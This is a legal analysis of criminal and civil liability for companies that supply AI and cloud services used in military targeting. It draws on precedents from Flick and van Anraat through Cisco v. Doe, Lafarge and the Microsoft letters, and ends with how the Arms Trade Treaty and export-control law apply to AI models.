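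Flick's conviction may not extend to everyone who sells to an army with a bad record, because it concerned support for the SS, which the main Nuremberg tribunal had declared a criminal organisation. No court has declared the armies that now use commercial AI criminal. In 1949 another American tribunal declined to convict the banker Karl Rasche for lending money to SS enterprises, even though he may well have known that they used slave labour. The judges compared lending money to selling any other commodity. Their decision is hard to reconcile with Flick's conviction, and a defence lawyer for a cloud company would cite it.

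Two more recent cases come from the Netherlands. In the 1980s, the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that textile makers also use. He said he had believed it was for textiles. In 2007, the court of appeal in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes for gas attacks on people in Iraq and Iran. It found he was aware that Iraq would use the gas in the ordinary course of events, because he knew what sort of regime he was dealing with. His final sentence was sixteen and a half years. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors could not prove that he knew of any plan to destroy the Kurds as a group.

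Guus Kouwenhoven was a Dutch timber merchant in Liberia whose companies brought in weapons for Charles Taylor's forces. He also provided vehicles and men. After years of conflicting judgments, including a complete acquittal in 2008, a Dutch appeal court sentenced him in 2017 to nineteen years in prison for arms trafficking and complicity in war crimes. It held that he had knowingly accepted a considerable chance that Taylor's forces would commit such crimes with his help, which Dutch law calls conditional intent. This is easier to prove than the purpose that Article 25(3)(c) requires, so the case is a weak guide to how the ICC would rule.

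Van Anraat is the closest of these men to an AI supplier, because his product was useful, legal and not itself a weapon. The court convicted him because of what he knew about his particular buyer, who was already notorious for using poison gas. A model has many more innocent uses than thiodiglycol, even inside an army, so it is harder to infer the same knowledge from a sale.

### When the strike was a mistake

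In all of these trials, the principals undoubtedly meant to commit their crimes. Many AI cases will be different, because staff who trust a false output may believe they are attacking a barracks. Scharf and Bazzy suggest asking whether the staff's reliance on the software was a reasonable mistake of fact. Article 32 of the Rome Statute is more lenient, because a mistake of fact excuses the accused if it negates the required mental element, and even an unreasonable mistake can do so if it is honest. If nobody other than the supplier has a mental element that makes the attack criminal, there is no principal crime for the supplier to assist.

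In *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), published by the Asser Institute in The Hague less than a month after the strike, the institute's researcher Marta Bo agrees that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. But Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that the attackers intended to hit civilians, knew that they would, or consciously took the risk. Because recent satellite images plainly showed a school, Bo thinks it would be hard to argue that those responsible neither intended an unlawful attack nor accepted the risk of one.

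Bo is right that prosecutors can infer a state of mind from carelessness, but the conclusion about Minab seems too quick. A playground that anyone could have seen is strong evidence that planners who never looked were negligent, but it is evidence of recklessness only if they realised that the file might be out of date or that nobody had checked it. CNN's sources later said staff had ignored warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and those warnings would be much better evidence of recklessness.

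Even proof of recklessness might not be enough. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. It followed the Red Cross's commentary on the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which a person acts wilfully if they accept the possibility of a result without being certain of it. The Rome Statute is generally stricter, though Scharf and Bazzy favour some scholars' view that its general rule, Article 30, leaves room for consciously accepting a risk. ICC judges rejected that view in 2009 in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, and Coco reports that the court has generally required a high degree of certainty about the outcome.

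If the planners of such a strike were reckless, a prosecutor seeking to convict the supplier would also have to prove that the supplier knew they were approving targets despite serious doubts about them. Knowing that planners use the software quickly would not be enough, because they can decide both quickly and carefully when the targets are easy to identify.

### Developers as commanders or conspirators

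Bechrakis observes in *Code of War*, a 2026 blog commentary, that judges did not develop these doctrines with AI in mind, but would apply the existing rules more carefully rather than replace them. Others want to extend different doctrines to cover developers who would not be liable for aiding and abetting.

Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate", and the programmers, procurement officers and operators who shape its behaviour as its commanders. Military commanders can be guilty of war crimes committed by their subordinates if they should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This amounts to a negligence standard, which is far easier to prove than knowledge.

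Scharf and Bazzy's main example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used to score Palestinians from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled Hamas operatives. Analysts often spent about twenty seconds on each name it produced, mainly checking that the person was male. They argue that when a system filters targets this heavily, the people who choose its data and set its threshold make the real decision. That is a fair description if the reports are accurate. But the army's own Unit 8200 developed Lavender, and the argument applies much less well to a commercial developer with no say over the threshold.

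Coco gives two reasons why software can't be a subordinate. Command responsibility requires subordinates who commit crimes, which software can't do. It also requires effective control over people, meaning the material ability to prevent crimes or punish those who commit them, and control over a tool doesn't meet that requirement. A developer may be able to switch off its model but can't order a pilot to turn back or put an officer on trial. Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept that AI has no intent, and would discipline the humans around it.

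Another difficulty is that Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies the "should have known" rule only to military commanders and people effectively acting as such. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Calling a software executive a commander would not by itself make negligence enough for liability. Applying the negligence standard to developers may also be unfair, since a programmer could become a war criminal through a careless choice of training data. Scharf and Bazzy are right that the people who shape a system should answer for what they knowingly contribute, but accomplice liability already allows for that.

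Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, considers joint criminal enterprise instead. Under the extended form of this doctrine, a person who shares a criminal plan is also guilty of further crimes by other members if those crimes were a natural and foreseeable result of the plan and the person went ahead despite knowing they might happen. For example, if a group agrees to drive people from a town at gunpoint, a member who intends no killing can still be guilty when another member shoots someone.

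Winter believes that software developers working inside armed forces, and some at defence contractors, could be criminally liable. Developers of general commercial software rarely would be, because they have little connection with the soldiers and often write code with no particular use in mind. Winter would presume that they can't foresee the soldiers' crimes.

This proposal has two weaknesses. First, Winter acknowledges that the plan must itself be criminal, but also suggests that military developers' common purpose will usually be to prepare to fight an enemy, which is ordinarily lawful. A developer who helps to build a weapon for a lawful war has not joined a criminal plan, even if soldiers then commit crimes in that war. Second, Winter sets aside aiding and abetting because of the phrase "specifically directed" in Tadić, although the Yugoslav tribunal had ruled in 2014 that specific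 direction is not an element of aiding and abetting. Without that requirement, there is much less reason to look for a substitute.

Judges have also been wary of extended joint criminal enterprise. It does not appear in the Rome Statute, and the tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia found no basis for it in customary law as of 1975. The doctrine also would not solve the problem of "hard AI crimes", since, as Coco argues, it still requires someone to commit the further crime.

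### Four suppliers

Suppose an army is accused of bombing homes in a border province, and four companies supplied it with AI. An engineer at the first customised a tool for the bombing, knowing that officers planned to kill the residents. An executive at the second renewed a contract after credible reports of such attacks. The third sells the same model to everyone and knows nothing specific about this army. The fourth supplied a model that misclassified a clinic as a command post, an error no test had revealed, and officers honestly relied on the result.

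This table gives the likely result for the people responsible at each company, assuming that the model had a substantial effect on the strikes.

| | Customary law (knowledge) | Article 25(3)(c) (purpose) | Article 25(3)(d) (group crime) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customises a tool for a known criminal plan | Guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Continues after credible reports of crimes | Possibly guilty | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
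| Supplies generally | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Model fails unexpectedly | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The engineer who customised the tool could still argue that they were only doing their job. This is a poor defence even under the purpose standard, because someone who shapes a tool to fit a crime is trying to make that crime easier. Such an engineer might even be a principal. Coco imagines a data analyst who hides a targeting system's false positives, an engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who authorises the strike, all intentionally carrying out a common plan. They could be guilty as co-perpetrators if the plan was virtually certain to result in the crime and would have failed without each person's contribution.

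The executive who renewed the contract is the hardest to judge. The position resembles that of Taylor, who kept supplying rebels whose crimes were well known, but a newspaper report that an army has bombed homes does not establish that the executive knew the company's model helped. A report that identifies the targeting system and describes a pattern of deliberate attacks would come much closer. If the attacks were the policy of a group of officers, Article 25(3)(d) could apply even though the executive wanted only the revenue. Either way, the executive could be liable only for crimes that the company assisted after the executive learned the truth, not for earlier help given in good faith.

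The general supplier knows that some armies commit crimes, but that is not the same as knowing that its help will probably assist a crime by this army. The developer of an open-weight model is usually in the same position, since it may never learn that the army downloaded the model. If the developer released a version for this army's targeting staff after reading about the attacks, it would look much more like the executive.

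The developers of the failed model can argue that the officers committed no intentional crime and that nobody at the company knew the model would fail. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, explains why the second defence may often be available with machine learning. Even the programmers of these systems can't always predict precisely how they will behave, particularly in changing surroundings such as a battlefield. It is therefore hard to prove that anyone was aware a particular harm would occur "in the ordinary course of events". The company may still have tested its model badly, but that would only be negligence.

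Greipl also distinguishes predictability from reliability, and a known error rate shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model misidentifies 1 building in 100, its errors are independent, and an army strikes 1,000 of its suggestions without checking any of them. The army can't know which buildings are misidentified, but it should expect about ten errors, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 20,000. A commander who knows this can hardly claim that civilian deaths were a surprise. The defence would reply that each crew aimed at what it believed was a military target, and courts have not settled whether knowing about errors in the aggregate is enough. A developer that disclosed the error rate and had good reason to expect human checks would still lack an accomplice's knowledge. A developer that kept supplying the model after learning that staff had stopped checking would find it much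 harder to argue that it lacked such knowledge.

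## Can a company be sued or prosecuted in national courts?

Unlike the International Criminal Court, national courts can order a company to compensate victims, and in some countries they can convict the company itself. For decades, foreigners who blamed an American company for another government's abuses usually sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law. On 23 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled out such suits in a case about surveillance technology. Victims of a military strike must now rely on laws that fit their cases less well.

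### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The plaintiffs in *Cisco v. Doe* practise Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese Communist Party outlawed in 1999, or are relatives of people who did. They allege that Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, helped build the system that Chinese officials used to find and torture Falun Gong members. The trial judge dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, so the higher courts had to assume the allegations were true.

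Justice Sonia Sotomayor sets out the allegations in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). The Chinese Communist Party wanted a nationwide surveillance system, the Golden Shield, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco's executives met China's president, and the company promised in its Chinese marketing to tailor the technology to the Party's campaign against Falun Gong. After Cisco won the contracts, its engineers in the United States built a system that analysed patterns of internet activity to identify individual Falun Gong members. They later added video surveillance, which the authorities combined with facial recognition. Officials allegedly used the system's information about detainees' families to threaten the detainees into renouncing their beliefs.

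The plaintiffs sued in 2011 under two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim over a civil wrong that violates "the law of nations", but it doesn't list those wrongs. The Supreme Court had held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that judges could cautiously add to the few that lawyers recognised in 1789. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 creates a right to sue any individual who "subjects" someone to torture under a foreign state's authority. One plaintiff, an American citizen, sued two Cisco executives under that act.

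The Court ruled for Cisco by six votes to three on the Alien Tort Statute and for the executives by eight to one on the torture act. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, gave two reasons why judges may not create new rights to sue over violations of international law. First, such cases nearly always involve foreign policy, because even a suit against an American company requires a judge to examine a foreign state's alleged crimes. Second, creating rights to sue is Congress's job. The Court's recent decisions require judges to leave it to Congress if there is even one sound reason to do so, and Barrett thought there always would be one in these cases. On the torture act, she reasoned that to "subject" people to torture means to cause them to undergo it, whereas an accomplice is at least one step removed.

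Sotomayor replied that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. She argued that the Congress of 1789 expected judges to recognise such claims, and that refusing victims a hearing can damage foreign relations too. Here, Congress and successive presidents had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and China had not asked the Court to stop the suit. She also cited a study that found only about 300 suits under the statute by 2022, of which 52 succeeded. In her discussion of the torture act, which the other two dissenters did not join, she argued that a company that fits out a torture chamber with all the necessary tools subjects the victims to torture.

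Sotomayor has the better argument about foreign policy, since judges could have rejected harmful suits one at a time. Barrett's argument about Congress is harder to answer, and it means Congress could restore these claims by passing a law.

The ruling ends almost every claim under the Alien Tort Statute for violations of international law, including genocide, torture and war crimes, whether the defendant is accused of committing the violation or helping with it. According to the law firm White & Case's summary, *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026), only three kinds of claim survive: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. The ruling also ends aiding-and-abetting claims under the torture act, though victims can still sue the torturers. White & Case expects companies to pay less in settlements, which had been many plaintiffs' best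 hope.

The Court did not decide whether Cisco did what the plaintiffs allege, or whether such conduct would be wrong. Cisco did not dispute before the Court that international law recognises aiding and abetting. The ruling means that a developer that builds a custom tool for persecution can no longer expect a suit under either statute, but it does not make that conduct lawful under other laws.

### What remains in American law

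The Anti-Terrorism Act expressly allows American victims of international terrorism, and their families, to sue anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance to the attack. They can do so only if an organisation that the United States has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation committed, planned or authorised the attack. Few armies are on that list (Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps is a rare exception), so the act offers little to the victims of a state's air strikes. It matters here mainly because the Supreme Court, in applying it, explained when a technology company aids and abets a killing.

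In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They alleged that the companies' algorithms recommended Islamic State videos and that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that an accomplice must consciously and culpably take part in a wrong so as to help it succeed. It reasoned that the algorithms treated Islamic State's content like everyone else's and that the companies had done nothing special for the group or for this attack.

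The Court did not require a supplier to know every detail of an attack. Judges weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a weaker showing of one requires a stronger showing of the other. The Court did not rule out claims against a company that provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells unusually dangerous goods. It cited a 1943 case about a drug company that had sent a doctor far more morphine than any normal practice could use.

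Two years later the Court applied similar reasoning to guns in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico had sued American manufacturers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. A federal law protects gun makers from most suits over criminals' misuse of guns, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales. The Court unanimously held that it had not. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, and failing to police dealers more strictly was mere inaction. A merchant who sells ordinary goods on the open market does not become an accomplice merely by knowing that some buyers will misuse them.

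These two decisions protect a developer that sells every customer the same model on the same terms, even if it knows that some armies commit crimes. They give much less protection to a developer that acts as Cisco allegedly did, because a tool that singles out members of a persecuted group is not a neutral product, and engineers who keep improving it for the persecutor are actively helping.

Victims can also sue under state law, usually in the state where the company is based, for wrongs such as battery, wrongful death or negligence. Most states recognise a claim for knowingly and substantially assisting someone else's wrong. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* interpret federal statutes, so they don't bind state judges on this point, but state judges may well follow *Taamneh* because it draws heavily on the common law. Negligence seems the best fit for a faulty model because the victim doesn't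 have to prove that anyone intended a crime. A judge would still have to accept that the developer owed a duty of care to strangers in a foreign war.

Such suits can last decades. In 2001 a group of Indonesian villagers sued ExxonMobil over killings and torture they blamed on soldiers guarding its gas operations in Aceh. Their claims under ordinary tort law survived years of appeals, and the company settled shortly before trial in 2023. The case shows that plaintiffs can bring a serious claim against a company over a national army's conduct without relying on the Alien Tort Statute. But the soldiers were guarding ExxonMobil's own plant, which is a much closer connection than most AI suppliers have to a military strike.

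American criminal law covers more of this conduct than civil law does. Under federal law, genocide and war crimes are offences, accomplices are punishable as principals, and prosecutors can charge companies as well as people. But prosecutors must generally prove that an accomplice intended to help the crime succeed, and the War Crimes Act excludes deaths that are collateral damage from a lawful attack. Only the government can bring these charges, and an administration that ordered a strike, or armed the ally that carried it out, is unlikely to prosecute the company whose software helped.

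### When the customer is the American military

If the parents of a child who died at the school in Minab sued a company whose software helped prepare the strike, they would probably claim negligence, alleging that the company failed to flag outdated intelligence. *Cisco* rules out a claim under the Alien Tort Statute, and the torture act has never covered killings by American forces acting under American authority. The company would have several defences that a supplier of a foreign army would not.

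The parents can't sue the United States for the strike itself, because the government has kept its immunity for the military's combat activities in wartime. The closest precedent suggests that the immunity can protect suppliers too. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the government and the companies that had built Aegis, the ship's computerised system for tracking and attacking aircraft. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed both claims in *Koohi v. United States*. It reasoned that during combat the armed forces owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against, and that allowing claims against the manufacturers would impose that duty indirectly.

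That reasoning would cover a large part of the parents' case. It is more persuasive for a decision by the crew than for a defect the Navy knew nothing about. In 2009 another federal appeals court used a similar argument to protect contractors who had worked under military command at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Judge Merrick Garland dissented because nobody had shown that the military authorised the abuse. His objection matters for AI as well, because a supplier has a weak claim to share the government's immunity for something the government neither ordered nor approved.

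The government contractor defence is separate and has more exact conditions. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine helicopter that crashed into the sea. The co-pilot drowned, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

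- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The defence exists because a jury that punished the supplier would be second-guessing the government's choice of design. To explain the defence's limits, the Court imagined that the government had ordered a stock helicopter that happened to have such a hatch. The defence would not apply in that case, because the government would have made no choice about the hatch that a lawsuit could upset.

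A general-purpose model looks a lot like the stock helicopter. The Pentagon does not specify how a commercial developer trains its model or how often the model may invent facts. The developer might therefore fail the first condition, whereas an integrator that built a targeting function to the Pentagon's requirements might meet it. The third condition could matter even more. If a developer knew that its model presented old records as current and kept quiet about it, the defence would fail. If it disclosed the problem and the military went ahead, the defence would be much stronger. (A prosecutor would not have to overcome *Boyle*, which concerns only civil claims.)

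Judges may also refuse to decide a case because it raises a "political question", one that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. The court in *Koohi* rejected this argument, but in 2007 the same appeals court accepted it in *Corrie v. Caterpillar*. Palestinian families and the parents of Rachel Corrie, an American activist, had sued Caterpillar over deaths they blamed on bulldozers it had supplied to the Israeli military. The United States government had paid for the bulldozers, so the judges thought a ruling against Caterpillar would condemn American foreign policy. A supplier of AI to Israel could rely on *Corrie* if American aid paid for its contract, but its argument would be weaker if Israel bought the service commercially with its own money.

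Even a good claim can fail for lack of evidence, because the government may withhold information that would endanger national security. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, saying it had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed the suit by six votes to five, ruling that it could not go ahead without an unjustifiable risk of exposing state secrets. Logs of a model's output to a targeting officer are obvious candidates for being withheld on the same grounds. Together these defences make a suit over an American strike very unlikely to succeed, even if the supplier was plainly careless.

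### Lafarge: a French court convicts a company

European prosecutors have gone further, but their clearest success involved payments to terrorist groups, not help for an army. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the cement company Lafarge of financing terrorism and violating international sanctions. *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), a report by Justice Info, describes how the company kept its plant in north-east Syria running in 2013 and 2014. It paid nearly €5.6 million to Islamic State and two other armed groups, partly to get its lorries and workers through their checkpoints.

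The court fined Lafarge €1.125 million, the maximum under French law, for financing terrorism. The company and four former executives must jointly pay another €4.57 million for the sanctions violations. Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, received six years in prison, and his deputy Christian Herrault received five. Both went to jail straight after the verdict. The heads of the Syrian subsidiary received five years and three years, with two years of the shorter sentence suspended. The court also convicted several intermediaries. Lawyers for Lafont and Herrault said they would appeal.

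Lafarge's lawyers argued that the armed groups had extorted the money. The judges replied that the company was free to close the plant and had gained from the arrangement, including an advantage over Turkish competitors. Kiefer and Lavite (2026), who both work for organisations that took part in the case, explain two other parts of the reasoning in *An unprecedented verdict*. The court held that knowing what the groups did was enough to prove the executives' intent, even though they did not share the groups' ideology. It also held the parent company responsible for payments by its Syrian subsidiary, because the parent controlled the subsidiary's strategy and kept it in business with loans. A developer could not count on escaping liability in France by signing its military contracts through a local subsidiary.

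Lafarge's conviction would rarely be a precedent for prosecuting a company that supplies a national army, because the offence was financing terrorists. A second inquiry, into Lafarge's alleged complicity in crimes against humanity, is more relevant. That inquiry is still open, and no court has decided whether Lafarge is guilty. In 2021 France's highest criminal court ruled that investigators could pursue the charge. It held that accomplices need not share the perpetrator's aims if they know that the perpetrator is committing or about to commit crimes against humanity and their help makes those crimes easier. It added that knowingly paying millions to an organisation with a purely criminal purpose could be enough, even if the payer's motive was commercial.

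An army does not have a purely criminal purpose, even when some of its units commit terrible crimes. A French prosecutor would therefore have to connect an AI supplier's help more closely to the crimes themselves. But the supplier could not defend itself by showing that it only wanted the revenue.

Lafarge also shows that a conviction does not necessarily compensate anyone. About 190 former Syrian employees asked to join the case as victims. The court refused because it regarded financing terrorism as an offence against the public interest that does not directly harm individuals.

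### Lundin and the French surveillance companies

The Swedish trial of oil executives Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter may be more relevant to AI suppliers than the Lafarge case, because it concerns crimes by a state's own forces. The two men ran Lundin Oil, which explored for oil in what is now South Sudan. In 2021, prosecutors charged them with complicity in grave war crimes between 1999 and 2003. Prosecutors say the company asked the Sudanese government to secure its area of operations, knowing that the army and allied militias would have to take the area by force. Those forces then attacked civilians, according to the prosecutors. Both men deny the charges.

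There is no verdict yet. On 30 October 2026 the court postponed its judgment from 3 December to 17 February 2027 because it needed more time to write it (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026). One of the defence lawyers said that anything but a complete acquittal would be unthinkable (Johansson, *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, 2026).

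Lundin allegedly influenced where the army fought, whereas an AI supplier usually influences how an army fights. A conviction would still show that executives can be accomplices to a national army's crimes without supplying a weapon or wanting anyone to die. The relevance of an acquittal to AI suppliers would depend on the judges' reasons. If they found too little evidence that the company's requests led to the attacks, the ruling would have little bearing on a supplier whose surviving software logs could provide evidence of such a link.

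Swedish courts can hear the Lundin Oil case even though the alleged crimes took place in Africa. A lawyer quoted by Chang (2026), in *Lundin Oil Case*, attributes this to their gravity and their connection with Sweden. But few prosecutors could afford many such cases. The proceedings began in 2014 and have become the largest criminal trial in Swedish history, and the defence has submitted a bill of up to 800 million kronor, according to Andersen (2026), in *Nu kommer nästa miljonnota i Lundinmålet*.

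France has also investigated companies for selling software much like the system in *Cisco*. Amesys supplied Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with a system for monitoring internet traffic, and Nexa Technologies, a successor business, sold surveillance technology to Egypt. Human rights groups filed complaints, and in 2021 investigating judges placed both companies and several executives under formal investigation for suspected complicity in torture and, in the Egyptian case, also in enforced disappearances. In late 2022 a Paris appeal court, without ruling on guilt, upheld the decision to place Amesys under formal investigation but annulled it for Nexa and its executives.

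The French complaints got further than the Falun Gong lawsuit against Cisco, partly because of procedure. In France, victims and some organisations can ask an investigating judge to open a criminal inquiry, and the judge can then seize documents and question executives. In the United States, the Falun Gong plaintiffs had to show they had a right to sue before they could see Cisco's full files. In cases about conduct as secret as military targeting, access to evidence may matter more than small differences in the legal test.

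### The letters to Microsoft

On 2 December 2025 seven organisations sent Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith, a letter warning that the company and its officers could be liable for Israel's crimes in Gaza. The letter, Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2025), is the most detailed public attempt to make a legal case against a company that supplies an army with cloud and AI services. Most of its allegations come from press investigations, and no court has tested them.

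The strongest allegations concern Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's engineers allegedly worked with the unit every day and built a separate area of Azure to its specifications. By July 2025 it held 11,500 terabytes of data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Sources in the unit told reporters that officers had used the calls to find bombing targets in Gaza and to check who was near a planned strike. If these allegations are true, Microsoft did much more for the unit than the social media companies did for Islamic State in *Taamneh*.

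Other allegations cover the wider military. Microsoft reportedly sold Israel's defence ministry 19,000 hours of engineering support for $10 million. It also provided "communications and messaging services" to the air force unit that manages the database of potential targets. The groups say the military used Microsoft's AI products 64 times as much in March 2024 as in September 2023. Neither this figure nor the 200-fold increase that the Associated Press reported shows what the military did with the products.

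The groups apply the Yugoslav tribunal's test of knowledge and substantial effect. To show knowledge, they list warnings by human rights organisations, United Nations officials, courts and Microsoft employees. Two of the court rulings are weaker support than the groups suggest. The International Court of Justice found that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, not that Israel was plausibly committing genocide, as Joan Donoghue, its president at the time, later explained. The California judge said that Israel's conduct might plausibly amount to genocide, but he dismissed the case before him as a political question.

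A larger problem is that the warnings help show that Microsoft knew about Israel's alleged crimes, but not that it knew what Azure contributed to them. The engineers' daily contact with Unit 8200 might establish this if emails or testimony showed that they or their managers knew how the unit used the calls. The groups also do not connect any named strike to a Microsoft service. International judges can consider the effect of help on a whole campaign of crimes, but someone suing over a relative's death would normally have to show that the service contributed to that death.

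The groups go too far when they claim that Israel could not have acted on this scale without Microsoft. They rely partly on an Israeli colonel who credited cloud companies in general, and Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon. The test they apply requires only a substantial effect, so they did not need this claim.

The legal bases vary a lot in strength, and the Supreme Court has since removed two of them. Its decision in *Cisco* reversed the appeals court ruling that the groups had cited six months earlier. Their claim against Microsoft itself under the torture act was already doubtful, because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that only human beings can be sued under it. The International Criminal Court could prosecute only individuals, and it might apply the stricter purpose standard to them. The groups also list American criminal statutes, under which American prosecutors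 would decide whether to bring charges.

That leaves state tort law and European law. The groups list claims under the law of Washington State, where Microsoft is based, for assault, battery, wrongful death, false imprisonment and unfair business practices. A Palestinian family could bring some of these, but time limits or the arguments that succeeded in *Corrie* could defeat them. The business practices claim instead concerns whether Microsoft misled the public about how Israel used its products.

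The European claim is probably the easiest to prove, because a regulator would not have to show that anybody died because of the data. Microsoft kept most of the Unit 8200 data in the Netherlands and some in Ireland, and the GDPR, the European data protection law, applies to processing by companies established there. Gearóid Ó Cuinn, the director of GLAN, one of the seven groups, argues in the press release *Microsoft’s aiding of Israel’s genocide against Palestinians exposes company and its leadership* that the European dimension is critical because companies including Microsoft host significant infrastructure in Europe for Israel's military targeting.

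Even so, the groups overstate the likely penalty. They calculate a maximum fine of $11.27 billion, 4 per cent of Microsoft's annual revenue. That ceiling applies to breaches of the basic rules on lawful processing, which mainly bind the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data. Here that was presumably the Israeli military. Microsoft would say it was only a "processor", storing data on a customer's instructions. A processor must tell the customer if it thinks an instruction is illegal, but the maximum fine for breaching that duty is 2 per cent of revenue, or about $5.6 billion. Regulators rarely impose anything near the maximum, and a fine would punish Microsoft for mishandling data rather than for helping to kill people.

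Microsoft did not respond when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked it about the allegations. In the same month as the letter, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate the company's processing of Israeli military data. A coalition including several of the original groups sent a second warning in December 2026, described in Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The coalition asked Microsoft to publish the full findings of its review of the Unit 8200 contracts and to open an independent investigation into its other Israeli government contracts. Neither letter is a lawsuit, and no court is publicly known to have held an AI developer or cloud provider liable for a military strike.

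The letters could still matter in a later case because, from 2 December 2025, Nadella and Smith could no longer plausibly say they had not been told of the allegations about Unit 8200 and the target database. But a plaintiff or prosecutor would have to prove that the allegations were true and that the company kept helping after its executives had good reason to believe them.

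## Does arms-transfer law cover AI models?

Criminal and civil courts usually judge a supplier after people have died, whereas arms-transfer law is supposed to stop dangerous exports before they leave. It mainly binds states, which agree by treaty or policy to refuse certain exports. States pass the duty on to companies by requiring export licences and punishing those that export without one. In the United States, a wilful breach can bring up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to show that the customer misused the goods.

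Arms-transfer law generally applies only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner. An American developer that sells a model to the American military exports nothing, so no arms-transfer rule required anyone to assess the risk to Iranian civilians before Central Command used Claude. Poland's purchase of Maven was different because an American company supplied a foreign army.

### What the Arms Trade Treaty covers

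The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, is the main global agreement on conventional weapons. Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and China are parties. Israel and the United States, where most leading AI developers are based, signed it but never ratified it, so it does not bind either country.

Article 2 of the Arms Trade Treaty lists eight categories of arms: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Article 3 adds the ammunition they fire. Article 4 adds parts and components, but only if a state exports them "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" one of the listed weapons. A "transfer" means the export, import, transit, trans-shipment or brokering of these items.

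A general-purpose language model is plainly not on this list. A model fine-tuned for targeting, meaning trained further on military data for that task, is a harder case. If it runs on board a combat aircraft, one could call it a component, but nobody can assemble an aircraft from a file. If it were exported inside a missile, it would be covered in practice, because the exporting state would have to assess the missile as a whole. The same model sold separately, to rank targets at headquarters, would fall outside the treaty, although this difference would matter little to the people being bombed.

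Remote access fits the treaty's wording even less well, because the customer sends questions to a server and the model stays where it is. The treaty also has no rule on technical support, such as sending engineers to adapt a model for an air force. Article 5 encourages states to apply the treaty to the broadest range of conventional arms, so a government could choose, but is not required, to treat targeting software as covered.

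For the items it covers, the treaty sets two main tests. Article 6(3) forbids a transfer if the state knows, when it authorises it, that the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes. If Article 6 does not forbid an export, Article 7 requires the state to assess the risk that the arms could be used to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law, and to consider measures that would reduce that risk. The state must refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains. States disagree about whether "overriding" lets them weigh the risk against benefits to peace and security.

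### Control lists and technical assistance

National export controls cover much more software. Many of them follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on a list of munitions and a list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The lists bind companies only once governments write them into national law. The munitions list covers software "specially designed" for military command, control and intelligence, as well as equipment for acquiring and identifying targets. A version of a general model fine-tuned to rank an air force's targets probably meets that description, but the general model itself doesn't meet it merely because an army finds it useful.

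The European Union's military list closely follows Wassenaar's. Under a common position adopted in 2008 and since amended, member states assess applications to export listed items, including software sent electronically, against eight criteria. The second criterion requires them to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the customer might use the item in serious violations of humanitarian law. A targeting model that falls outside the Arms Trade Treaty can therefore still need a licence in the EU. The risk test is also stricter than the one in Article 7 of the treaty, because a clear risk is enough for refusal whether or not it outweighs other considerations.

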